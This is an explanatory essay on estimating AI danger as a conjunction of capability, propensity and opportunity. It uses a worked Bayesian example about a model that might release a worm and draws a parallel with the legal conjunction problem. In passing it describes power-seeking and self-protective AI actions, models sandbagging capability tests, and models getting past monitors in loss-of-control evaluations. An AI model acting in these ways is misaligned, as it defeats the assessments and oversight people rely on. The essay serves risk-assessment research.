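# Danger as a conjunction of capability, propensity and opportunity: how the evidence combines

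## What it means to treat danger as a conjunction

Safety researchers often treat an AI system as dangerous only if three things are all true: it can cause a given harm, it tends to attempt that harm, and it has an opportunity in which the attempt would succeed. This makes danger a conjunction, a claim that is false if any of its parts is false. Testers mostly gather evidence on each part separately, and combining it is harder than it looks, because even conclusive proof that a system can do harm doesn't show whether it would.

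Suppose a language model could write a worm that copies itself from computer to computer and wipes the disks. In months of testing, it has shown no tendency to write one, either unprompted or at a user's request, and it runs on a machine with no network connection. The model does not currently pose this danger because it lacks both the propensity to write a worm and the opportunity to spread one. Connecting the machine to the internet would give it the opportunity, though it would still have no inclination to write a worm. If the model were instead retrained to go along with such requests but kept offline, any worm it wrote would stay on that machine until somebody carried it out on a memory stick. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing benchmarks fit European AI rules, gives a similar account of serious cyberattacks, in which knowledge of vulnerabilities becomes dangerous in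 combination with access to computer systems and a tendency to disregard rules.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability (C) means that the system can carry out the harmful act when it tries. The condition "when it tries" matters because a model that refuses a task and a model that cannot do it may both produce nothing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as a hidden property that explains success across tasks, and more of it never hurts. It describes a propensity as a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours, where too much can do as much damage as too little. One of its examples is a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias, so it regularly fails to produce the best schedule even though it could.

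Propensity (P) means that the system tends to attempt the harmful act in circumstances it will actually meet. This doesn't require ill will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, points out that self-protective or power-seeking actions can be useful for whatever objective a system has. Going along with a malicious user also counts as propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) separates propensity from ability by giving models tools that simulate a dangerous capability and testing whether they choose to use them.

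Opportunity (O) means that the system has the access it needs and that safeguards would not stop the attempt. Access is close to what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, such as internet access, permission to run code, or the chance to prompt other AI systems. Safeguards could also be a separate condition, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists them separately from opportunities. Grouping the two is a matter of convenience, and it is harmless as long as we remember that they need different evidence, since an open network port and a monitor that isn't running are different facts.

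A model's capability, propensity and opportunity each depend on the particular harm and setting. An offline model has no opportunity to spread a worm, but it can still mislead the engineer who reads its output. Capability also varies, because a user can supply a skill that the model lacks. The *Playbook* notes that how close a system comes to its maximum capability depends partly on the resources available to it, so a test without tools measures only what the model can do without them. The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. It asks developers to test a model with tools and surrounding software that match its expected use.

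Of the three, propensity depends most on the setting. If a model says in a chat that it doesn't object to being shut down, that is very little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Propensity is also a matter of how often a model attempts something, so the scale of deployment matters. A model that attempts something once in a hundred thousand conversations will do it about ten times in a million. Assigning a probability to P therefore requires first defining what would count, for example "at least one serious attempt during a year of deployment".

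Danger (D) then means that C, P and O all hold for the same harm. In practice, it is easy to overlook the requirement that the harm be the same. Suppose a model could write a worm, tends to flatter its users, and has access to a company's email. It has a worrying capability, a bad propensity and a real opportunity, but each relates to a different harm. An assessor therefore needs to identify a pathway, which is one specific route from the system's actions to serious harm, with its own C, P and O.

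The conditions also depend on one another. A system that is good at getting past safeguards creates its own opportunities, so evidence of that skill bears on both C and O. This dependence will complicate the arithmetic later.

### Odds and likelihood ratios for one hypothesis

Evidence rarely settles whether a condition is met, so the rest of the subject uses probabilities. The easiest place to start is capability alone, leaving propensity and opportunity aside for now.

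The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Suppose the prior for "this model can write a working worm" is 10%. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the probability that the hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false, which here is 10% to 90%, or 1 to 9.

Now the model passes a test. A result like this is an indicator of capability if capable models produce it more often than incapable ones do. Its strength is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Say that 80% of the models that can write a worm pass the test, and that 8% of the models that can't also pass, perhaps because they memorised a similar solution in training. The likelihood ratio is 80/8 = 10. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising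 probabilities, has a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 10 = 10/9

Odds of 10 to 9 correspond to a probability of 10/19, or about 53%.

Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 can write a worm, and 80 of those pass the test. Of the 900 that can't, 72 pass anyway. So 80 of the 152 passes are genuine, which is again 53%. Even with a likelihood ratio of 10, a pass only raises the assessor's probability from 10% to about even. A fail would lower it to about 2.4%, because 20 capable models fail along with 828 incapable ones.

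The word "likelihood" is confusing because it means the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, while most people want to know the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls the terminology unfortunate but by now unavoidable. The 80% above is how often capable models pass, not the chance that a model which passed is capable.

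A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies a hypothesis's odds by 10, not its probability, which in the example rose from 10% to 53%, a factor of 5.3. This factor, the posterior probability divided by the prior probability, is the probability ratio. The two ratios can disagree about which of two hypotheses a piece of evidence favours more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, the fact that a student passed an exam supports two hypotheses about which courses the student took. The probability of the first rises by a factor of 1.88 and its odds by 2.16, while the probability of the second rises by a factor of only 1.42 but its odds by 106.2. The ratios can disagree because probabilities stop at 100%, so a hypothesis that starts at 70% cannot become more than about 1.43 times as probable, however decisive the evidence. This matters a lot for a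 conjunction because each condition has its own prior probability and therefore its own limit.

### Three kinds of evidence

If the worm-writing model passes a second capability test, also with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, the odds of C rise from 10:9 to 100:9, and its probability reaches 92%. If the second test reuses problems from the first, a model that passed the first from memory will pass the second the same way, so the extra result is worth much less than another factor of 10. Even when the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, both results are evidence only about C.

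A coding test bears on capability (C), a test with stand-in tools bears on propensity (P), and an audit of the machine's network settings bears on opportunity (O). Three encouraging results from these different tests don't reinforce each other as three coding tests do, because each bears on a different condition. Nor can an assessor simply multiply the odds of danger by their likelihood ratios; the proper rules need a separate worked calculation. Even without that calculation, though, it's clear that a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. With C at 92% and P at 1%, the probability of danger is at most 1%, and a third coding test won't raise that limit.

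Some events show capability, propensity and opportunity all at once. If a worm that the model wrote and released on its own turns up on computers across the city, nobody needs to estimate the three separately. Such events are the best evidence there is, but for the worst harms they come too late to be useful, so researchers stage such events instead.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used all three kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 leading models 29 evaluation tasks and combined the results into separate scores for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability, and the ability to get past monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores, reasoning that risk is high only when all three are high. Separately, they built 20 contained scenarios with 20 test cases each, and counted a failure only when the model completed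 the whole harmful course of action and the monitor missed it. The multiplied score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate across models, and 0.57 with the failure rate across individual pairs of model and scenario.

That is decent evidence that simple tests of the parts are informative about the whole. It also illustrates why capability scores are not enough, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. But the correlation doesn't show that the product is a probability. Halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so a product of 0.1 cannot be read as a 10% chance of anything. The correlation is probably also higher because the scenarios were built around the same traits that the tasks measured.

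Staged events are limited as evidence because the people who design them supply the opportunity. A failure in a contained simulation shows that the model had the capability and propensity to fail there, but not whether the real setting offers a similar opportunity. A run without a failure is even harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the capability or the propensity, or the safeguards may have caught the attempt. Each explanation has different implications for the next deployment, where the tools and the monitor may have changed.

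### How the split entered AI evaluation

The idea of splitting a threat into parts is much older than AI evaluation. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent. In AI, the early reference point is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* sorted the tests that developers ought to run into dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to. The paper gave less space to opportunity, but it recommended tight control over a model's network access and tools, and it warned that some of the risk depends on factors outside the model, about which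 model evaluations reveal less.

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment to be harder to evaluate than capability, because a tester has to show that a model behaves well across a very wide range of settings, including ones that nobody has thought of. They also offered a shortcut, which is to count a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This treats P as certain, so the assessment depends on C. The result is a valid upper bound, since danger can't be more probable than capability, and it avoids the hardest measurement. But it also puts every sufficiently capable model in the same class, which was tolerable when few models were near the threshold. Once many are, the shortcut no longer separates the models that need strict confinement from the ones that don't, and developers need evidence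 about propensity and safeguards to tell them apart.

International research agendas have since taken up the pairing. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and colleagues compiled from a conference of more than 100 participants, put capability and propensity assessment under one heading. It described assessing propensities as necessary and the science of doing so as nascent. Scientists and officials who met in Singapore again in May 2026 to revise the agenda still asked for both kinds of assessment, but they called propensity assessment "useful" rather than "necessary". "Useful" is arguably more accurate, because an assessor who is willing to assume the worst about propensity does not need to measure it. The revised agenda also states that the tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

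"Cannot rule out" means that a clean result lowers the probability of a condition without bringing it close enough to zero, much as the failed coding test left a probability of 2.4%. An assessor therefore ends up with several middling probabilities, some more precise than others, and has to combine them into a single Pr(D), the probability that C, P and O hold together. To do this, the assessor needs to know whether to use a separate probability for each condition or the probability of each condition given the others, and how to combine them.

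## A worked calculation with one model and three tests

Suppose a company wants to run a coding model on its internal network, and an assessor has to estimate how probable it is that the model will release a worm there. The assessor starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model can write a working worm (C) and 0.1 that it would make at least one serious attempt in a year of use (P). The probability that it would have the access it needs, and that the safeguards would miss the attempt (O), is 0.4. These numbers are invented. So is the convenient assumption that the three conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether one of them holds doesn't change the probability of the others. The prior probability of danger is then just the product:

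Pr(D) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

The assessor can request tests of each condition. Like the coding test described earlier, every test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if its condition holds and 8% of the time if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 10. Each test responds only to its own condition, and the tests' errors are independent.

Suppose the assessor runs three capability tests and all three are alarming. The odds of C start at 1 to 1 and grow tenfold with each result, reaching 1,000 to 1, which is a probability of 0.999. The probabilities of P and O are unchanged, so Pr(D) is 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040, about twice its value before the tests.

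If the assessor instead runs one test of each condition and all three are again alarming, the odds of C rise from 1:1 to 10:1 (a probability of 0.909), those of P from 1:9 to 10:9 (0.526), and those of O from 2:3 to 20:3 (0.870). Multiplying the three probabilities gives Pr(D) = 0.416. Danger is now about ten times as probable as it was after three capability tests, though the number of tests and the strength of each are the same.

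An assessor in a hurry might skip the conditions and apply all three ratios directly to the odds of danger. Those odds start at 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 10 × 10 × 10 gives 1,000 to 49, a probability of 0.953. The answer is the same in both cases, because the calculation has no place for which condition each test was about. It is more than twice the right answer in the second case and about 24 times the right answer in the first. (With one test per condition, 1,000 is the correct ratio for comparing a model that meets all three conditions with one that meets none, but that is a different question.)

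### How much a capability test can reveal about danger

The mistake is easier to see with 1,000 models like this one. On the assessor's numbers, 20 are dangerous, 480 are capable but lack the propensity or the opportunity, and 500 can't write a worm. A capability test flags 16 of the 20, 384 of the 480 and 40 of the 500. It therefore flags 80% of the dangerous models and 43% of the others (424 of 980). Its likelihood ratio for danger is 80/43, or about 1.85, even though its ratio for capability is 10. Of the 424 harmless models it flags, 384 can write a worm, so the test is right about their capability.

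The general formula takes two steps. Let λ be the test's likelihood ratio for C, and let a be the probability of an alarming result if C holds, so that a/λ is the probability if it doesn't. Every dangerous model is capable, so the probability of an alarming result given D is a. A model that isn't dangerous may or may not be capable, so for those models we need a weighted average:

Pr(alarming | not-D) = a × Pr(C | not-D) + (a/λ) × Pr(not-C | not-D)

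Dividing a by this average cancels the a, which leaves

likelihood ratio for D = 1 / [Pr(C | not-D) + Pr(not-C | not-D)/λ]

Here Pr(C | not-D) is 480/980, or 0.49, and Pr(not-C | not-D) is 0.51. With λ = 10, the result is 1.85, which matches the result from the count.

Making the test better increases λ, which shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves the first alone. The ratio for D therefore has a ceiling of 1/Pr(C | not-D). If c and d are the prior probabilities of C and D, this ceiling is

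(1 − d)/(c − d) = 0.98/0.48 = 2.04

A perfect capability test would pick out exactly the 500 capable models, of which 20 are dangerous, so the probability of danger would be 4%. The three capability tests, with a combined λ of 1,000, already gave that maximum to two decimal places.

The same ceiling applies in forensic science. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, describe a suspect whose DNA matches a sample from a pub where someone committed a crime. With laboratory error and contamination excluded, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 8,286 for the claim that the DNA is the suspect's, but only 8.56 for the claim that the suspect is the offender. Their priors for the two claims are 0.117 and 0.001. If we assume that the offender's DNA was certain to be in the sample, those priors limit the ratio for guilt to 8.6, so a more precise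 DNA test would hardly have helped the prosecution. The ratio for guilt rose to 8,747 when Fenton and Neil added a different kind of evidence, the testimony of two witnesses, one of whom reported a confession.

### Why reassurance goes further than alarm

Reassuring results can lower Pr(D) without a matching limit. A reassuring result has a λ below 1, and as λ falls towards zero, so does the likelihood ratio for D. In the example, a reassuring result turns up 20% of the time if the condition holds and 92% of the time if it doesn't, so λ is about 0.22. Three reassuring capability tests would lower the probability of C to about 0.01 and Pr(D) to 0.0004, a fiftyfold drop, whereas three alarming ones only doubled Pr(D).

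Danger requires all three conditions, so reassuring evidence about any one of them can push Pr(D) towards zero. Alarming evidence about one condition, however, cannot raise Pr(D) above the probability that the other two hold. Even if the model can certainly write a worm, Pr(D) is only the probability that P and O both hold, which is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Engineers know this pattern from series systems, which work only if every component works. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) describes the usual way to diagnose one, which is to test components until one fails, showing that the system is defective, or until all have passed, showing that it works. For an AI assessor, a missing component means safety instead of failure. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Davis, Denning and Saltos distinguish a safety feature's "risk reduction worth", its importance for reducing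 the risk further, from its "risk achievement worth", its importance for keeping the risk at its present level. For the worm, making capability impossible would remove the risk, and making it certain would double the risk.

The usefulness of the asymmetry depends on how good the reassuring tests are. If the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), it could fail all three capability tests for the same reason, and the second and third failures would add little to the first. One failure alone leaves Pr(D) at about 0.007. *The Singapore Consensus* lists this as an open problem and calls for efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to bring out in the laboratory.

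A developer can also make a condition less likely to hold, for example by cutting the model's network access, without needing a test to show that the model was already harmless.

### Odds within a condition, probabilities across conditions

The rule for combining the evidence has two parts. Repeated signals of one condition multiply that condition's odds by their likelihood ratios. Across independent conditions, it is the probability ratios (posterior divided by prior) that multiply. For one alarming test of each condition this gives

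1.82 × 5.26 × 2.17 = 20.8

and 0.02 × 20.8 is 0.416, as before. The table shows what one alarming test does in each case.

| Condition tested | Prior | Posterior | Probability ratio | Likelihood ratio for D | Ceiling on the ratio for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.5 | 0.909 | 1.82 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Propensity | 0.1 | 0.526 | 5.26 | 5.76 | 12.25 |
| Opportunity | 0.4 | 0.870 | 2.17 | 2.23 | 2.58 |

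The second part of the rule works because Pr(D) is a product both before and after the tests, so the ratio of its new value to its old one is the product of the same ratios for its factors. Philosophers of science reached the underlying result while studying a different problem, which is that evidence supporting a hypothesis H often seems to support "H and X" as well, even when X is irrelevant. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, prove that if adding X to H makes no difference to how probable the evidence is, the likelihood ratio is smaller for "H and X" than for H alone, unless H makes X certain, but the probability ratio is the same for both.

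The probability ratio is the same for H and for "H and X". By Bayes' theorem, the two ratios are Pr(E | H)/Pr(E) and Pr(E | H and X)/Pr(E), and their numerators are equal by assumption. In the worm example, H is capability and X is "propensity and opportunity". An alarming capability test multiplies the probabilities of C and D by 1.82 each, but its likelihood ratio is 10 for C and 1.85 for D.

Hawthorne and Fitelson see the unchanged probability ratio as a reason against using that ratio to measure support, since evidence for H ought to support H more than it supports H with an irrelevant addition. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, likewise argue that forensic scientists should express the value of evidence as a likelihood ratio. Both views are plausible when the question is how strongly a test supports a claim. But an assessor who wants Pr(D) needs to calculate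 a probability, and the unchanged ratio makes that arithmetic easy.

Because a probability can't exceed 1, the least probable condition has the most room to rise. A tenfold rise in a condition's odds makes danger 5.26 times as probable if the condition's probability started at 0.1, but only 1.10 times as probable if it started at 0.9. This is why the propensity test accounts for most of the change in the probability of danger in the table.

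### Why the separate ratios for danger do not multiply

In a more careful version of the hurried assessor's shortcut, the assessor would multiply each test's likelihood ratio for danger itself instead of the ratios of 10. The product, 1.85 × 5.76 × 2.23 = 23.7, gives a posterior of 0.33, which is closer but still too low. The true posterior is 0.416, which corresponds to a joint ratio of 34.9.

With two tests, we can prove exactly when the product falls short. Let x be the factor by which the first result multiplies Pr(D), and y the factor for the second. The tests concern different, independent conditions, so together they multiply Pr(D) by xy. A probability ratio r converts into a likelihood ratio L(r) by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds:

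L(r) = r(1 − d)/(1 − rd)

The joint ratio L(xy) exceeds the product L(x) × L(y) exactly when

(1 − xd)(1 − yd) > (1 − d)(1 − xyd)

Expanding both sides and subtracting the right from the left leaves d(x − 1)(y − 1). This is positive when x and y are both above 1 or both below 1, so the joint ratio is larger than the product exactly when both tests point the same way. The joint ratio is smaller than the product if the tests point in opposite directions, and equal to it if either test is uninformative.

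When the capability and propensity tests are both alarming, the joint ratio is 11.6 and the product of the separate ratios is 10.7. If the third test is also alarming, the gap widens, with a joint ratio of 34.9 and a product of 23.7. When two results are reassuring, the joint ratio is again larger than the product, but this puts it closer to 1, so an assessor who multiplies the separate ratios will be slightly too reassured.

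The reason is that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the tests are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In an example from Fenton and Neil, a DNA match with a ratio of 100 and an eyewitness with a ratio of 5 combine to give 500, but only 300 if the witness already knew about the match. The worm tests don't influence each other in this way. They are independent once we know which conditions hold, and if D is true, we know that all of them do. But if we know only that D is false, seven combinations of conditions remain possible, and the tests are no longer independent.

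Suppose the assessor knows that the model is not dangerous, and the capability test then comes back alarming. The model is probably capable, so one of the other conditions is now more likely to be missing. The probability of propensity falls from 0.082 to 0.066, and the chance of an alarming propensity test falls from 13.9% to 12.8%. Because one alarming result makes the other slightly less likely when the model is harmless, the propensity test's ratio for D rises from 5.76 to 6.27 after an alarming capability test.

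Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, describe the same problem in expert systems, programs that attached a fixed strength to each rule linking evidence to a hypothesis. In their example, someone draws balls from one of three equally likely urns, putting each ball back. One urn has equal numbers of black and white balls, one is all white and one is all black. A black ball on the first draw is no evidence that the urn is mixed, because the chance of black is one half whether or not it is. But a black ball drawn after a white one proves that the urn is mixed. The effect of a black ball changes because the hypothesis "not mixed" covers both the all-white and all-black urns, and the first draw changes their relative probabilities.

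*Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson, 1985) covers cases where exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, and where tests are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation. It proves that at most one test can then change the probability of any given hypothesis. The eight combinations of C, P and O are such hypotheses, and all three tests change the probability of the one in which all the conditions hold. So the tests cannot meet all the independence assumptions that multiplying requires.

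An assessor who prefers likelihood ratios can still get the right answer by taking the tests in order. Taroni and colleagues' rule is to multiply the first item's ratio by the second item's ratio given the first, and so on, which here gives 1.85 × 6.27 × 3.01 = 34.9. The order changes each test's ratio but not the total. The capability test has a ratio for danger of 1.85 if it comes first and 2.40 if it comes last, so its strength as evidence of danger depends on what the assessor already knows about propensity and opportunity.

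### Choosing the next test

Suppose the assessor with three alarming capability results and a Pr(D) of 0.040 has money for one more test.

| Next test | Pr(D) if alarming | Pr(D) if reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth capability test | 0.0400 | 0.0398 |
| First propensity test | 0.210 | 0.009 |
| First opportunity test | 0.087 | 0.013 |

The difference between 0.0400 and 0.0398 is unlikely to affect any decision. The propensity test could easily affect one, for instance if the company requires extra monitoring whenever Pr(D) is above 0.05. The test will be reassuring about 85% of the time, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.040, so the assessor shouldn't expect bad news. The test is worth running because either result would change the estimate by a factor of more than four.

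Real evaluators may often be in this assessor's position, because AI evaluation has mostly measured capabilities, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe. Cost can be one good reason for that. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the mathematics of choosing the order of tests when each test shows for certain whether its condition holds. For a conjunction of independent conditions, the order with the lowest average cost starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to the probability that its condition fails.

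At the original priors, the failure probabilities are 0.9 for propensity, 0.6 for opportunity and 0.5 for capability. If all tests cost the same, the assessor should test them in that order and will need 1.14 tests on average, compared with 1.70 in the reverse order. The propensity test should come first unless it costs more than 1.5 times as much as the opportunity test. A convincing propensity test could well cost more than that, because it has to cover many settings, and then an audit of the network should come first. If the conditions are dependent, there is no such simple rule, and Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete, so in practice assessors have to settle for approximations.

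### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation depends on several assumptions that real assessments often break:

- The conditions are independent before any testing. *PropensityBench* offers some support, with a correlation of only about 0.10 across models between general capability and safety. But general capability there means a model's rating on a public chat leaderboard, which is a long way from skill at writing worms. A wrong assumption of independence can do real damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts the trial of Sally Clark, where a paediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths in one family, although genes or surroundings can put a whole family at risk. Clark's conviction for murder was later overturned. Without independence, the separate probabilities of C, P and O only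 confine Pr(D) to a range.
- Each test responds to one condition only. A model too weak to carry out a harmful act may look well behaved on a propensity test.
- Repeated tests of the same condition go wrong for unrelated reasons, which shared test problems or sandbagging would prevent.
- The assessor knows the likelihood ratios and the priors. If the propensity test had a ratio of 3 instead of 10, one alarming test per condition would give a Pr(D) of 0.20 instead of 0.416. If the ratio were 10 but the prior for P were 0.01, the answer would be 0.07.
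- There is one pathway, and its conditions stay the same during testing. If the company gives the model new tools or changes the monitor halfway through, the earlier results describe a different system from the one it is about to deploy.

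## Legal claims made of several elements

Courts have had to combine findings on separate conditions for much longer than AI evaluators have. A plaintiff who sues for negligence typically has to prove three elements: the defendant breached a duty of care, the breach caused harm, and the harm amounts to damages that a court can compensate. In most civil cases the standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, which scholars usually read as a probability above 0.5. Suppose a plaintiff proves each element to 0.6. If the elements are independent, the probability that all three hold is

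0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

A plaintiff can meet the standard of proof on every element of a claim that is, as a whole, probably false. Schwartz and Sober (2017) report in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* that legal scholars have reached no clear consensus on whether such a plaintiff should win. Similarly, an assessor who finds capability, propensity and opportunity each "more likely than not" can't conclude from those findings alone that danger is more likely than not.

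### Cohen's objection and Dawid's reply

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started the modern debate with *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, a driver sues an insurance company that refuses to pay after a crash. The two sides dispute how the crash happened and what the contract covers. If the driver proves each point to a probability of 0.6 and the points are independent, the probability of both is only 0.36. Cohen argued that common law courts accept a conjunction principle, under which two claims that each meet the standard of proof also meet it together. Ordinary probabilities don't follow this principle, so he concluded that the standard of proof can't be an ordinary probability, and proposed a different kind of probability for the courts. He also thought it unfair to demand more of plaintiffs who have already proved every issue.

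The statistician A. P. Dawid replied in *The Difficulty About Conjunction* (1987). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dawid argued that the difficulty disappears if we measure how much the evidence supports a claim with likelihood ratios, instead of with the claim's probability given the evidence. By that measure, several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them.

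This is easiest to see with two witnesses to one fact, a case that *Evidence, probability and relative plausibility* (Aitken, Taroni and Bozza, 2022) works through. The fact has a prior probability of 0.5, and either testimony alone would raise it to 0.6. Each testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so together they have a ratio of 2.25 and raise the probability to 0.69. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 would be a mistake. But both testimonies are evidence of a single condition, like several coding tests of one model. The driver's two issues are separate conditions, and Aitken and colleagues rightly treat them as a separate problem.

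Dawid's reply works less well for separate elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak that the likelihood ratio for "A and B" can be lower than the ratios for A and B individually. For instance, if two independent elements each have a prior probability of 0.5, and their likelihood ratios are 10 and 1.5, the ratio for the pair is 3.6.

Still, if each piece of evidence depends only on its own element, as in the worm calculation, the combined likelihood ratio can't fall below the weakest of the separate ones. Whenever the whole claim is false, at least one element is false, and that alone makes the evidence less probable by a factor of at least the weakest ratio. A court that required a minimum likelihood ratio could therefore keep Cohen's principle in such cases. But a claim could meet that minimum and still be less likely than not, just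 as danger was in the worm calculation despite a joint ratio of 34.9.

### Elements that depend on one another

Schwartz and Sober think that figures like 0.216 exaggerate the problem, because the elements of a legal claim are rarely independent. The multiplication rule that holds in every case is

Pr(A and B and C) = Pr(A | B and C) × Pr(B | C) × Pr(C)

Only the last factor is the probability of an element on its own. Each of the others is conditional on the elements after it, and in a coherent story these conditional probabilities are often high. If negligence had only two elements, fault and causation, and the probability of fault given causation were 95%, the probability of causation would have to be just over 52.6% for the whole claim to exceed 50%.

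Some elements even imply others. Lawyers often list "duty" and "breach of duty" separately, but nobody can breach a duty that doesn't exist. The probability of a duty given a breach is therefore 1, so listing the duty separately doesn't make the claim less probable. If the last element is worded as "the plaintiff suffered damages from the breach", it can be true only if all the earlier ones are, so the whole claim is exactly as probable as that element.

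If three elements each have a probability of 0.6, their joint probability can be anywhere from zero to 0.6, depending on how strongly they exclude or support one another. In most lawsuits the elements plausibly support one another, since careless acts tend to cause injuries. That assumption is weaker for dangerous AI systems, because a system that is able to write a worm may have no inclination to write one. A closer legal comparison may be an exception that Schwartz and Sober mention, the crime of possessing a gun as a convicted felon. Having a gun and having a conviction appear to be independent, so multiplying their probabilities is the right calculation.

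### What judges tell juries

Dependence between the elements narrows the gap between their probabilities and that of the whole claim, but doesn't close it. Schwartz and Sober attribute the paradox to the legal assumption that proving each element is *sufficient* to win. If it is only *necessary*, the contradiction goes away. A claim whose three independent elements each have a probability of 0.6 then passes a preliminary test but can still fail as a whole. They credit the legal scholar Dale Nance with making this point in 1986.

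On this view, going through the elements is an "entailment check". A story can't be more probable than any fact it entails, so a single element with a probability below 0.5 defeats the claim. If every element is above 0.5, the jury must still consider the story as a whole.

Schwartz and Sober read the model jury instructions of 55 state and federal jurisdictions to find out which rule American courts use. In 11 of the 47 civil sets and 15 of the 45 criminal sets, the instructions require jurors to find for the plaintiff or convict once each element has enough proof. Idaho's instruction for first-degree murder, which has five elements, is an example. The remaining sets treat proof of the elements as necessary but not sufficient, are ambiguous, or don't divide the claim into elements.

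Classifying them took some judgement. For example, the survey treats "each element" as meaning each one separately, but "all the elements" as possibly meaning all of them together. Civil courts also sometimes use special verdict forms, on which jurors answer yes or no to each element. If every answer is yes, the plaintiff wins, and a juror who accepts each element but doubts the combination has no obvious place on the form to record that doubt.

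The survey is decent evidence against Cohen's view of the law. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, see good reason to think every common law system has some form of the conjunction principle, but most of the instructions surveyed don't clearly contain one. How jurors decide is less certain. Schwartz and Sober know of no study in which juries found for claimants who had proved each element but not the whole claim. Research on jury reasoning suggests that jurors build a story of the entire case, so they may decide on the story first and fill in the elements to match.

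### Comparing the two sides' stories

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue, in their theory of proof called relative plausibility, that jurors compare the two sides' explanations and that in a civil case the more plausible one wins. Jurors judge plausibility by such things as coherence, simplicity, how much of the evidence an explanation covers, and how well it fits what they already know.

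The theory's greatest strength is that it resembles how jurors deliberate. Jurors don't put numbers on a witness's honesty, and Allen and Pardo object that any such numbers would be made up. They also point out that the meaning of one item of evidence depends on all the others, so a fact that looks incriminating at first may later help the defence. The conjunction problem hardly comes up, because jurors compare whole stories and have no reason to multiply probabilities.

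The theory fits the formal rules less well. Fewer than 40% of the jurisdictions in Schwartz and Sober's survey tell jurors to decide for the side with the stronger case, and a defendant doesn't normally have to offer a story.

Aitken and colleagues reply that probability can do everything Allen and Pardo ask for. A juror or an expert can consider all the evidence together by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that links items of evidence through conditional probabilities. The numbers don't have to be arbitrary either. In a project on sexually motivated murders of children, senior police officers' estimates of the conditional probabilities were very close to the frequencies in a database of known cases.

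For the conjunction problem, Aitken and colleagues also turn to comparison. In the driver's case there are four possibilities:

- The driver is right about both the crash and the contract: 0.36.
- The driver is right about the crash only: 0.24.
- The driver is right about the contract only: 0.24.
- The driver is wrong about both: 0.16.

The driver's story is the most probable of the four. They argue that this should be enough, even if the story isn't more probable than the other three combined. The legal scholar Edward Cheng had proposed much the same rule in 2012.

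Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two views are compatible. Relative plausibility describes the jurors' task, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory provides a consistent way to do it, using the posterior odds of one side's explanation against the other's. In Lazic's example, a plaintiff has proved two independent claims to a probability of 0.7 each, so the probability that both are true is 0.49, just short of the standard. Lazic instead multiplies the odds, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, gets 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour, and concludes that the supposed paradox "disappears".

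### "All hold" against "none holds"

Lazic's figure of 5.4 is the probability that both claims are true divided by the probability that both are false, or 0.49/0.09. This leaves out the remaining 0.42, which is the probability that only one claim is true. The plaintiff should lose in those cases too, so the odds that the plaintiff deserves to win are 0.49 to 0.51.

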